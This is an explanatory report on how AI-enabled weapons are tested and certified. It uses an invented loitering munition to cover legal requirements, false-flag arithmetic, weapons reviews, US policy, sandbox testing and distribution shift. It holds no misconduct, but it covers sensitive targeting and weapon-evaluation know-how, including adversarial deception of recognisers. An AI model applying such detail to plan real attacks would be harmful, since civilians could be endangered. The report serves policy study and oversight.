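# How Military AI Is Tested and Certified Before Operational Use

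## What has to be shown before a military AI system is used

Before a state uses an AI-enabled weapon in combat, it tests and certifies the weapon to establish that it will operate within the law of armed conflict, its orders and its safety limits. An AI-enabled weapon has a learned model, meaning software that gets its behaviour from example data, that helps find, identify, select or engage targets. The evidence comes from tests in isolated environments, simulation, live trials and examination by people independent of the developer. Officials then have to combine this evidence into a single judgement.

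AI and autonomy are different things, though they often appear together. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, treats autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine and AI as one means of doing the task. A weapon can have either without the other, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives examples of each case. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy radar transmitters on its own from the early 1990s, long before learned image recognition was practical. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can recognise and track targets by themselves, but an operator reportedly makes the final decision to attack. The learned part of a system is usually harder to test, whether or not a human approves each strike.

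### An invented example

Consider an invented weapon, a loitering munition: a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Its orders allow it to attack only armoured vehicles, only inside a marked box of 5 by 5 km, and only for 30 minutes. A camera feeds a learned recogniser, which classifies the objects below. After launch the munition picks its own target, while an operator keeps a radio link for calling off the attack. Before first use, the owner has to show three things:

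1. It attacks only the permitted class of target.
2. It stays inside the box.
3. It stops when the operator orders it to.

These claims are close to what American policy already calls for. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote that existing procedures ensure that such weapons function as intended, have geographic limits on their use and allow for termination.

None of the three is as simple as it sounds. At 100 km/h the munition crosses the box in three minutes, so on straight legs it would reach an edge about ten times in one mission, each time relying on a position fix that an enemy can jam or falsify. The stop order needs a radio link, and one of the main reasons for putting AI on a munition is to let it work without one. Russia's V2U, which according to Ukrainian intelligence is an autonomous loitering munition, can operate where radio control is impossible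 and a stop order cannot reach it. The owner of the invented munition must therefore decide whether it continues or abandons its mission when the link drops, and testers have to check that it does so.

The first claim affects whether US policy would class the hypothetical munition as autonomous or semi-autonomous. Autonomous weapons select their own targets, while semi-autonomous ones engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Pentagon's examples of such a group include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security points out that a class as broad as "any armored vehicle" may not be specific enough, although the Pentagon has not said how specific a group must be. If that class is too broad, the munition is an autonomous weapon and would face the stricter US approval process.

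### The rules behind the claims

An AI-enabled weapon has to satisfy several kinds of rule at once:

- The law of armed conflict: attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm.
- Rules of engagement: a commander's orders on when, where and against whom troops may use force.
- National policy: a government's own conditions, such as US Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons.
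- Safety limits: the weapon must not endanger its own crew or bystanders through accident or malfunction.
- Security: an enemy must not be able to take over the weapon, corrupt its data or easily deceive it.

No treaty sets how much testing is enough. A 2023 political declaration, summarised in the Department of Defense guidebook, asks states to test military AI rigorously within well-defined uses and throughout its life. When the guidebook appeared, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but Russia, China and India had not.

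### Why learned behaviour is hard to test

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. Suppose the munition were hand-coded to attack any object that is longer than 5 m, hotter than its surroundings and running on tracks. An examiner could read this crude rule, notice that it misses every wheeled armoured vehicle, and check the length threshold with objects of 4.9 m and 5.1 m.

Developers build a learned recogniser differently, by collecting thousands of images, labelling the ones that contain armoured vehicles, and running a training algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs the operational testing of AI-enabled systems, explains that the logic comes from patterns in the data. Nobody wrote the rule the model follows, so nobody can look it up. The model may have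 learned to rely on the shape of a hull and turret, or on the muddy fields where most of the armoured vehicles in the training images stood. Either way, it would score well on more images of the same kind.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) warns that small changes in a learned model's input may produce chaotic changes in its output, and that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee its behaviour. Testers therefore can't generalise from one case to a similar one as engineers often can with physical structures, where a bridge that holds 12 tonnes will also hold 11. A correct answer on one photograph of a tank proves little about the same tank with netting over its turret, and an enemy will look for such changes on purpose.

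Testers also cannot try every case. Twenty vehicle types, 12 viewing directions, 5 distances, 6 kinds of weather, 4 levels of light and 5 states of camouflage make 144,000 combinations, even with the vehicle alone in the picture. Large conventional programs are also too big to test exhaustively, so the contrast Kapusta and colleagues draw with deterministic software is easy to overstate. The more important difference is that engineers can read conventional code and reason about the cases they did not run.

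Retraining adds another problem because training involves chance, for instance in the starting values of the model's numbers, so the same data can yield a different model on each run. The Department of Defense manual tells testers to allow for this. A finished recogniser will usually give the same answer to the same image, but a retrained version may not. If a developer adds 2,000 snow scenes to the training data to improve performance in winter, the new system may be worse at something the old one did well in summer. Test results therefore apply only to the version tested. Even shrinking a model to fit the munition's small computer can alter its performance, and the manual requires testers to consider that effect too.

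The data a model encounters on the battlefield can also differ from the data it was built or tested on, a problem called distribution shift. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of testing in the US Air Force, calls it a certainty that models in service will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. For example, a recogniser trained without images of combine harvesters must still produce an output when one drives into view.

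Official procedures do not yet cover every kind of machine learning. The Department of Defense focuses its manual on supervised learning, or training on labelled examples, because it considers test procedures most mature there. The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, or to generative AI. It covers the invented recogniser but would not cover a munition that used a language model to plan its search.

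Much of the munition's software does not need machine learning. If ordinary code compares the munition's position with the edges of the box and handles the stop order, engineers can check much of the second and third claims by established methods, but the first claim depends on the recogniser.

### Assurance, verification and validation

Testing cannot remove all doubt about a system, so its owner seeks assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence, that the system meets stated claims in stated conditions. Kapusta and colleagues stress that no system is free of risk and ask whether the remaining risks are acceptable. Test results can inform that decision, but commanders and governments have to make it.

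The stated conditions make up the operating envelope, which is the terrain, weather, targets, time and enemy action a system is approved for. For the munition, this might be open farmland in daylight, without snow, and with jamming below a certain strength. The approval does not apply outside the envelope, even if the munition performs well there.

Verification is checking that a system meets its written requirements. Validation is checking that a system, or a simulation, is adequate for its intended real use. Say the munition's requirement is to pick out armoured vehicles in 95 of every 100 test images that contain one, and it manages 97. It has passed verification. But an armoured ambulance with a red cross on its side is an armoured vehicle too, and the law of armed conflict protects it. A munition that attacks ambulances can meet this requirement perfectly and still be unfit for war,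 and it is the job of validation to find that out. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of "validation data", by which they mean examples for tuning a model during development. A good score on those does not validate a weapon.)

Military testers divide their work in roughly the same way. Developmental testing looks for faults during design and checks whether the system meets its specifications. In operational testing, typical users try the system in realistic conditions to judge whether it works for its mission. The US Air Force has traditionally kept the two apart, according to the National Academies. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to its engineers, and one that passes moves on to operational testing. A system that fails operational testing returns to developmental testing.

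### The usual order of evidence

The programme office, the staff who buy the weapon, first turns the rules into written requirements and a proposed operating envelope. It gives these to the developer and the government's testers. The testers need to be involved this early because, according to the Department of Defense guidebook, engineers have to build the means of testing an autonomous system into its design.

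Testing starts in a sandbox, an isolated, instrumented environment where a system can fail without outside effects. The developer trains the model and tries it on the developer's own data. Government testers then run it on an independent test set, which they withhold from the developer and use only to judge the finished model. For the munition, this test set could be recorded images of tanks, tractors, buses and ambulances, with no aircraft involved. The testers pass on a frozen version of the model, its scores and a list of its known weaknesses.

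Simulation engineers put that version into a computer model of the whole munition, including its camera, flight controls and radio. They can run thousands of missions with different weather, targets and jamming. These runs are the first tests of the three claims together, and they include cases too rare or dangerous to stage, such as a stop order that arrives in the last second of a dive. An official must also accredit the simulation, which means deciding that it is good enough for one stated purpose. The test range then receives a set of predictions and a list of conditions in which the simulated munition failed or came close to failing.

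The developer's engineers and government testers fly real munitions on a range to check the simulation's predictions. An operational test agency, a military body separate from the programme office, then tests the weapon with ordinary soldiers operating it. The simulation engineers use the flight data to correct their model, and the agency sends its report to the people who will judge the weapon.

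The people assessing a military AI system should include examiners who had no part in building it. These examiners look for gaps in the data and may repeat tests. Lawyers carry out the weapons review, the legal examination of a new weapon. The programme office, or a safety team working for it, gathers the results and submits them for approval as an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence.

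In the United States, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon system before it is fielded, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need", which removes a check on the evidence but not the duty to produce it. The process is under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, and Gallego asked what would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing.

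In practice the steps overlap. The National Academies conclude that the old split between developmental and operational testing does not work for AI, because models need retraining as conditions change. The Department of Defense guidebook accordingly recommends a continuum, in which testing starts with the earliest prototypes and continues after the weapon enters service. It also describes a trade-off between the speed and quality of testing. If soldiers on the range discover that the munition mistakes combine harvesters for tanks, the developer has to retrain the recogniser, and testing of the new version starts again in the sandbox.

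## Turning law and military orders into testable requirements

Before testers can check whether a weapon obeys the law of armed conflict, engineers and lawyers have to restate each rule as something measurable, with a threshold and the conditions in which the threshold applies. Usually only part of a rule can become a number. Another part becomes a limit on where or when troops may use the weapon, and the commander who orders the attack remains responsible for the rest.

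### Operating limits

The order to stay inside the box is the easiest to convert. The edge is a line on a map, but the munition's position fix has some error and it needs time to turn. If the fix can be wrong by 30 m and a turn away from the edge takes 4 seconds, a munition flying at 100 km/h covers about 111 m during the turn and could stray 141 m beyond the line at which its software starts turning. Engineers could put that line 150 m inside the real edge, which would shrink the search area by about 12%. Testers can then check the requirement that the munition crosses the real edge in no more than 1 mission in 1,000, in winds up to a stated speed and jamming up to a stated strength.

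A dive at 100 km/h from 500 m away takes 18 seconds, so the requirement has to specify whether the 30-minute limit applies to the start of the dive or to the impact.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from its operator.

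### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage. The law also protects medical vehicles and any soldier who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight.

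Testers can count how many armoured vehicles the recogniser flags, meaning that it labels them as permitted targets, and how many civilian vehicles it flags by mistake. They need a separate figure for armoured ambulances. The owner can limit the munition's use to account for known weaknesses, for example by restricting it to full daylight if the recogniser misses red crosses in poor light. But distinction also depends on facts that the image doesn't show. An armoured vehicle may belong to the local police, or its crew may have surrendered an hour ago. Before launch, the commander has to judge from intelligence whether the armoured vehicles in the box are likely to be enemy vehicles still in the fight.

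Proportionality prohibits an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Testers can measure the physical factors, such as how far from its aim point the munition lands and how far its fragments fly. If fragments are dangerous out to 40 m, the owner can forbid attacks within 40 m of any building on the map. How much harm is excessive depends on what the attack would gain, and no test score can express that comparison. For example, the military advantage of destroying a tank that guards a bridge may be large in the morning but very small once the enemy has crossed.

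The munition makes this judgement harder because it selects its target after launch. The commander has to decide before launch, for any armoured vehicle the munition might find in 25 km² over half an hour. Limits on search area and flight time have a legal purpose as well as a safety one, because they leave less opportunity for the facts to change.

Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose means of attack that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if the target proves to be protected or the harm would be excessive. The duty to call off an attack is easy to turn into a testable requirement. For example, the munition could be required to break off in at least 99 of 100 trials when the stop order arrives at least 3 seconds before impact. Limits on use could require a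 working radio link at launch and a reconnaissance flight over the target area within the previous hour. The commander still has to decide whether that flight was enough and whether a different weapon would put fewer civilians at risk.

### Why an error rate needs an expected mix of vehicles

The most important numbers for this weapon come from the rule of distinction, and they are easy to misread. Suppose the munition detects 95% of armoured vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones. The 1% is a share of the civilian vehicles it assesses, so it doesn't mean that one attack in a hundred would be wrong.

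If the box contains 100 vehicles, 2 armoured and 98 civilian, the munition flags on average 1.9 of the armoured vehicles (95% of 2) and 0.98 of the civilian ones (1% of 98). About 34% of the vehicles it flags (0.98 of 2.88) are therefore civilian. If the munition dives on the first vehicle it flags, that is roughly the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle.

The same recogniser gives very different results in other places:

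| Armoured vehicles per 100 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are civilian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.5 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 20 | 19.0 | 0.80 | 4% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.98 | 34% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 100% |

In general, if *p* is the proportion of vehicles that are armoured, *d* the detection rate and *f* the rate of wrong flags among civilian vehicles, the share of flags that are civilian is

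*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*].

A requirement that gives only *d* and *f* leaves out *p*, which can matter more than either. If the owner wanted no more than 1 in 20 flagged vehicles to be civilian where 2 vehicles in 100 are armoured, *f* would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%. (The 1 in 20 is only an illustration, since the law of armed conflict sets no permitted error rate.) Showing that *f* is this low also takes many more test cases.

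The error rate also depends on the mix of civilian vehicles. Suppose 1 in 100 civilian vehicles in a test set is a combine harvester, and the recogniser wrongly flags 40% of harvesters and 0.6% of other civilian vehicles, for an overall rate of about 1%. If 10 of the 98 civilian vehicles in the box are harvesters during harvest season, the expected number of wrong flags rises from 0.98 to about 4.5, and 70% of all flags are now civilian, even though the model is the same.

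It also matters whether the 1% is measured per look or per mission. A munition that circles for 30 minutes may see the same bus ten times. If the error rate is 1% per look and the errors are independent, the chance of flagging that bus at least once is nearly 10%. The errors probably aren't independent, because whatever caused the first one may well cause another, so testers have to measure the rate over whole missions.

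A usable requirement for the munition would therefore need much more detail than "95% detection, 1% false alarms". It might require the munition to flag at least 95% of armoured vehicles and at most 0.1% of civilian ones over a full mission in daylight on open farmland, where at least 2 in every 100 vehicles are armoured and at most 1 in every 100 civilian vehicles is a harvester. Ambulances would have a separate, stricter limit. Alternatively, the owner could accept the 1% false-alarm rate and allow launches only over stretches of the front that civilians have left. The commander would then have to judge whether they have left.

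### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Lawyers examine these requirements and the test results in a weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) reports that during the drafting some states proposed an international body to review weapons, but the proposal did not win wide support. Each state reviews its own weapons, usually through lawyers in its defence ministry or armed forces.

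The United States is not a party to the protocol and reviews weapons under its own policy. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) says the duty arguably binds non-parties too, as customary law.

Reviewers have traditionally focused on whether a treaty or a general rule bans a type of weapon. A munition with an ordinary warhead would raise few problems under that test. The Lieber Institute notes that distinction, proportionality and precautions may also become relevant to the review of a learned model, because the model does part of what a soldier would otherwise do. Lawyers must also foresee the weapon's effects in its normal or expected use, which is difficult if nobody can explain how the model gets from an image to an answer.

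Test data partly makes up for this. Suppose testers report that the munition flags almost no marked ambulances in clear weather but 20% of them in fog. The lawyers could advise that its use is lawful in clear weather and away from evacuation routes, and that nobody should launch it in fog. These conditions become part of the operating envelope. The review is in effect legal advice, which decision-makers weigh along with technical and military advice. The Lieber Institute argues that if the lawyers find the normal use of a weapon unlawful, that finding should override any advice in favour of using it. Officials can still reject a lawful weapon for other reasons.

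The developer often holds much of the performance data, and contracts or trade secrets can prevent reviewers from seeing it. A government that wants the error rates for each vehicle type should secure access to them in the purchase contract.

### How far testing can settle legality

Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, argues that much of the legal review can be done through testing. Callahan, who works at Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, would require the owner to prove that a specific system, in a specific context, does its task consistently with the law, rather than ask whether an AI can be trustworthy in general. On this view, compliance with distinction depends directly on the training and test data. Callahan's example is a convoy of identical pickup trucks in a region where both civilians and irregular fighters drive them.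 Testers should already have tried the system on thousands of similarly ambiguous scenes, and special teams should have tried to trick it into breaking the law.

This is persuasive for tanks and tractors, which look different, but weaker for Callahan's own example. If the trucks really are identical, more images will not help the system tell them apart, and a test can show at most that it flags none of them.

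Callahan accepts that a simple accuracy score is no use for proportionality and proposes testing the recommendations of AI systems that plan attacks. The tests would check whether a system suggests a smaller munition or a different angle of attack when a target stands near a school, and whether it advises against the strike when the harm would be excessive. Tests like these can expose unintended tendencies. Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found that language models were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States or Britain than when advising China, Russia or India. But whoever writes a proportionality test has to decide beforehand which strikes are excessive, so a good score shows that the system agrees with their judgment.

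Assaad and Dorsey reply that technical performance does not amount to legal compliance. The law binds states and commanders, who cannot delegate their duties to a machine. Developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality into their systems, and Assaad and Dorsey suspect that doing so is technically impossible. They also doubt that any dataset can capture every aspect of a battlefield, where civilians come and go. They worry that developers will optimise what they can measure.

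They also point out that a system can pass its review and still contribute to unlawful attacks. They write that Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which support targeting decisions in Gaza, could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of Article 36. They mainly blame how the Israeli military used the systems, which produce so many targets that careful checking becomes difficult. In the American Project Maven, operators began using a video analysis tool for targeting, which the original assessment had not covered.

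The two sides are closer than they first appear. Callahan wants humans to oversee these systems and sees testing as the way to find out where they must do so, while Assaad and Dorsey want testing throughout a system's life. They differ on how much of the law a test can represent. An Article 36 review concerns the normal use of a weapon, so test results should count for a lot there, but the legality of a particular attack depends on facts that do not exist until the day of the attack. A wrong-flag rate of 0.1% could support a finding that troops can lawfully use the munition over open farmland, but a commander could not use that rate to justify launching it over a road full of refugees.

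### US Directive 3000.09

Under the glossary of the U.S. Department of Defense directive, the munition is an autonomous weapon, although Just Security treated the question as open. The glossary excludes general classes of targets from the term "specific target group". Even a single model of tank is too general, so "armoured vehicles" is too. The operator's ability to call off an attack does not change the classification.

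The classification determines who must approve the weapon, but every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through rigorous verification and validation, and realistic developmental and operational testing. The results must give sufficient confidence that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour and check that engineers can reprogram the system quickly. If the system is changed after initial operational testing, they must test it again to confirm that the changes have not weakened critical safety features.

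The directive contains no error rates, so the programme office would still have to propose and defend a figure such as 0.1% for the munition. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and states that this does not mean eliminating risk by never attacking. One under secretary oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

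Senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. At the first stage, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design and test plans and confirm that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The three then check the test results, operator training and the final legal review. Some weapons are exempt, such as operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attack. The munition searches for targets to attack, so it would not be exempt.

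The directive also requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each attack, and according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Parts of the requirement can still be tested. Operators must get clear feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off, so testers could put the munition in the wrong mode and time how long trained soldiers take to notice.

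In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law and spell out more of what human judgement involves. Weapons would need a means of intervention or termination and would have to keep records of how they selected targets, both of which an inspector can check. But with only 18 seconds between the start of a dive and the impact, an operator may have a working stop button and no time to form a judgement. Officials have to decide whether the time that testers measure is enough.

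The directive may have changed since, because the White House memorandum required an update by 3 September 2026 and a review every year after that. It is not clear whether the department has issued the new version. The memorandum calls for both rigorous testing and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", so a revision could tighten or loosen the rules. The memorandum also ordered officials to submit standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, for review before any publication. Gallego warned that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded weapons into harming civilians or friendly troops so that the United States loses access to foreign bases.

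Outsiders have few ways to judge how well the department follows its policies. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon would not comment on the senior review of any particular weapon. Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) described an October report by a congressional watchdog, which found that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines.

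### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

No international agreement sets the missing thresholds. States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2019 its parties adopted eleven guiding principles, which repeat the duty to review new weapons and call for risk assessment during design and testing. The principles are not binding and do not specify what a review must contain.

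The review conference of November 2026 did not change this. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* had counted 98 states in favour of one. Accounts differ on who blocked the mandate. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition, while *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The talks will continue until 2028.

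For now, each government sets its own thresholds and reviews its own weapons, and states have not agreed on a system for verifying one another's military AI. As a more modest step, the Lieber Institute suggests that states could explain how they carry out their legal reviews, even where they keep the results secret. This would at least let others see what evidence the reviewing lawyers ask for.

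## Testing the model in a sandbox with data its developers have not seen

Testers can check a limit on wrong flags, such as 0.1%, long before the munition flies by running the recogniser in a sandbox on images its developers have not seen.

### Kinds of sandbox

In computer security, a sandbox restricts what an untrusted program can do and which resources it can reach. AI researchers use the word for several other things. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) describes five overlapping kinds: simulations, digital twins, security ranges where testers stage attacks, environments for AI agents that use software tools, and regulatory sandboxes.

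In the EU AI Act, a regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement that lets companies develop and test a system under a public authority's supervision, with a plan at the start and a report at the end. Singh and colleagues caution that taking part does not validate or certify the system. The munition would not qualify anyway, because the Act does not cover systems made only for military use.

The Pentagon also has policy sandboxes, in which officials check a proposed use of AI against existing policy. They can conclude that policy allows the use and still not know how often the system makes mistakes.

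The US defence authorisation act for 2026 gave the Pentagon until April 2026 to set up a task force on computing sandboxes for AI, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. Lawfare describes the task force's job as helping to develop and deploy computing environments for AI across the department.

### How a test run works

Singh and colleagues divide a sandbox into eight parts. For the munition's recogniser, they might look like this:

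| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| System under test | One frozen version of the recogniser |
| Environment | Recorded camera images, fed in at the normal frame rate |
| Boundary | A computer with no link to the internet, the developer or any weapon |
| Inputs testers can vary | Choice of images, added blur, missing frames |
| Measurements | The answer, confidence score and response time for each image |
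| Means of intervention | A switch that halts the run |
| Evidence | Saved logs, settings, images and correct answers |
| Remaining risk | A list of conditions that the images leave out |

Before each run, technicians restore the computer to a saved state and load the frozen model. They check its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, which changes if anyone alters even one of the model's numbers. After the run, they save the results with the settings and software versions so that another team can repeat it and compare the answers. They need the software versions because updates to the surrounding software can change a result even when the model stays the same.

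The stage ends when one frozen version meets every limit in the written requirement and the testers can reproduce the result. Overall accuracy is a poor criterion because, if 2 vehicles in 100 are armoured, a recogniser that never flags anything is right 98% of the time. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) therefore also discusses recall (the detection rate) and precision (the share of flags that are correct). Neither measure includes the civilian vehicles that the model correctly leaves unflagged, so testers also need the wrong-flag rate.

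Sometimes the government cannot run this stage, because it has bought a finished product and has no way to feed images to the model inside. Testers then have to look for the model's typical faults by testing the whole system.

### How much a sandbox result can support

Singh and colleagues list fifteen properties of a sandbox for reviewers to assess, such as how closely its images match those of the real sensor, how realistic its timing is and whether others can repeat the run. A reviewer grades each property as strong, moderate, weak or absent for a particular claim. The claim can earn no more than the lowest grade among the properties it depends on:

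*L*(*D*) = min *e*(*d*),

where *D* is the claim, *e*(*d*) is the grade of property *d*, and the minimum covers every property that *D* needs.

Suppose the test images come from a much better camera than the one the munition carries. The test would then be weak evidence that the munition will wrongly flag at most 0.1% of civilian vehicles, whether the testers use 10,000 images or a million. It could still be strong evidence for a narrower claim, that this version of the model flagged at most 0.1% of the civilian vehicles in this set of images.

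The grades are judgements, and the rule does not give a probability that the weapon is safe, but it does make it harder to make up for the wrong kind of evidence by adding more of it. Singh and colleagues graded types of sandbox by how well they support claims about real-world use. No type earned a strong grade for matching real sensors or for showing that its results carry over to the field.

Singh and colleagues' threat model covers both harm that escapes from the sandbox and attacks that corrupt the evidence. In the first case, an intruder might steal the recogniser through a badly configured network. In the second, an employee might delete the failed runs, or a supplier might provide altered test images. The recogniser would be unchanged, but officials would approve it on false evidence. Singh and colleagues recommend logs that nobody can edit, separate people for separate jobs, and a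 test plan fixed in advance. These measures don't prevent an honest reviewer from reading too much into a good result.

### The four data sets

The Department of Defense manual on operational testing distinguishes four sets of data:

| Data set | Purpose | Do developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns from it | Yes |
| Validation | Developers use it to check learning and adjust training settings | Yes |
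| Test | Developers and testers use it to assess the finished model | Yes |
| Independent test | Testers use it to judge operational performance | No |

Government testers need access to all four. They cannot tell whether their own images are new to the model unless they know what the developer used, so the manual calls for contracts that give them the training data and the details of the model. A trusted agent, appointed with the test organisations, helps maintain the test sets.

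The validation data come from the same source as the training data, and the ordinary test data may too. High scores on them show that the model has done more than memorize individual images, but it may still rely on patterns that hold only for that source. The independent set must share no examples with the others. It must include familiar conditions, new conditions and some faulty inputs, and it should grow over time.

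The department's advice on this point is not entirely consistent. Its AI guidebook describes a common practice in which developers set aside 10% to 30% of the original data for testing and may give part of that to outside testers as an independent set. It also advises checking that the training and test portions are statistically similar. A test set made this way would be secret but would contain little unfamiliar data. Elsewhere, the guidebook warns that a test set can be too similar to the training data, or so different that the model fails without the testers learning much. For the munition, a sensible compromise would be to report results separately for familiar farmland, new farmland and conditions outside the proposed operating envelope.

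### Why the independent set needs unfamiliar cases

Unfamiliar data can differ from the training data in several ways. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layouts are different. If *x* is an image and *y* its correct label, the main kinds of distribution shift are:

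- **Covariate shift**, a change in *p*(*x*), the mix of images. Snow covers the fields.
- **Label shift**, a change in *p*(*y*), the mix of labels, while each type of object looks the same as before. The share of armoured vehicles falls from 50% to 2%, or a new type of vehicle appears.
- **Concept shift**, a change in *p*(*y*|*x*), the correct label for a given image. Friendly troops capture enemy tanks and start driving them.

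Testers can collect images of snow scenes and new vehicles, but more images will not help with the captured tanks, just as they would not help with Callahan's identical pickup trucks. The commander has to know about those tanks before launch.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how much a change of scene can reduce a recogniser's accuracy. The study used synthetic aperture radar, which builds pictures of the ground from radar echoes. Shaya trained a network to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle on sandstone and bare soil. It correctly identified 96.8% of vehicles in images of those scenes that were not used in training, but only 22.8% in images of factory, urban and woodland scenes. Random guessing would give 2.5%.

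The background was part of the reason. When Shaya trained and tested the network on images showing only a square around the vehicle, accuracy on the new scenes rose to 30.8%. In a separate test with ten types of military vehicle, Shaya blanked out the centre of each image, where the vehicle was. The network still identified 73.3% of the vehicles correctly from the strip of ground around the edge, compared with 99.1% for complete images and 10% for guessing.

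The munition's recogniser might lose less accuracy, because it uses a camera, it has to separate armoured vehicles from civilian ones rather than name 40 types, and a careful developer would train it on more than two plain scenes. But a developer who tested on held-out images of the original scenes would have measured 96.8% and had no indication that accuracy would fall to 22.8%.

Shaya also varied the angle from which the radar looked down. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. This drop matters for a munition that searches from one angle and dives at another. In a further experiment, the network was trained on images of 30 vehicle types taken at the test angle and images of 10 other types taken only at an angle 45° away. It labelled 89.5% of the test images of those 10 types as one of the other 30. Testers should therefore check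 how the munition's recogniser labels vehicles that the developer never meant it to recognise, such as combine harvesters.

Evidence from cameras supports the same conclusion. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested ready-made detectors on 3,316 frames of people and vehicles, including tanks, filmed in France and Norway. Only project members had the footage, so no public model could have trained on it. The best detector scored 29.3% on average precision, which ranges from 0 to 100% and is higher when a model finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

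Additional training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities raised the best score for aerial views from 18.7% to 27.1%, but lowered the best score for ground-level views from 29.7% to 21.9%. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that developers still need military training images. Their study gives no comparable score on familiar footage, so it does not measure how much accuracy the detectors lost. All its aerial footage also came from one site. The results still suggest that good performance on civilian images is weak evidence of how a detector will perform on a battlefield.

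### Combinatorial, differential and fuzz testing

Testers also need ways to choose inputs that are likely to expose faults. The manual names three.

**Combinatorial testing** covers interactions between conditions without trying every full combination. Take three conditions with two values each: clear or foggy weather, a bare or netted vehicle, and a front or side view. There are eight combinations, but four images include every possible pair of values:

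| Image | Weather | Vehicle | View |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Bare | Front |
| 2 | Clear | Netted | Side |
| 3 | Foggy | Bare | Side |
| 4 | Foggy | Netted | Front |

Image 4 will reveal the fault if the recogniser fails whenever fog and netting occur together, but all four images will miss a fault that appears only when a netted vehicle is seen from the side in fog. The method reduces the number of images needed by more as the number of combinations grows. For the 144,000 combinations of vehicle, direction, distance, weather, light and camouflage counted earlier, testers need only 240 well-chosen images to cover every pair of conditions, though at least 1,440 to cover every set of three. The method finds faults in the conditions that testers thought to list, but doesn't measure how common those faults will be in use.

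Differential testing compares systems that should give the same answer. Testers could run two separately built recognisers on 10,000 unlabelled images. If the two disagree on 150, at least one is wrong each time, and analysts need to label only those 150 images. The method cannot find cases where both recognisers make the same mistake, which may be common if both developers trained on the same public pictures.

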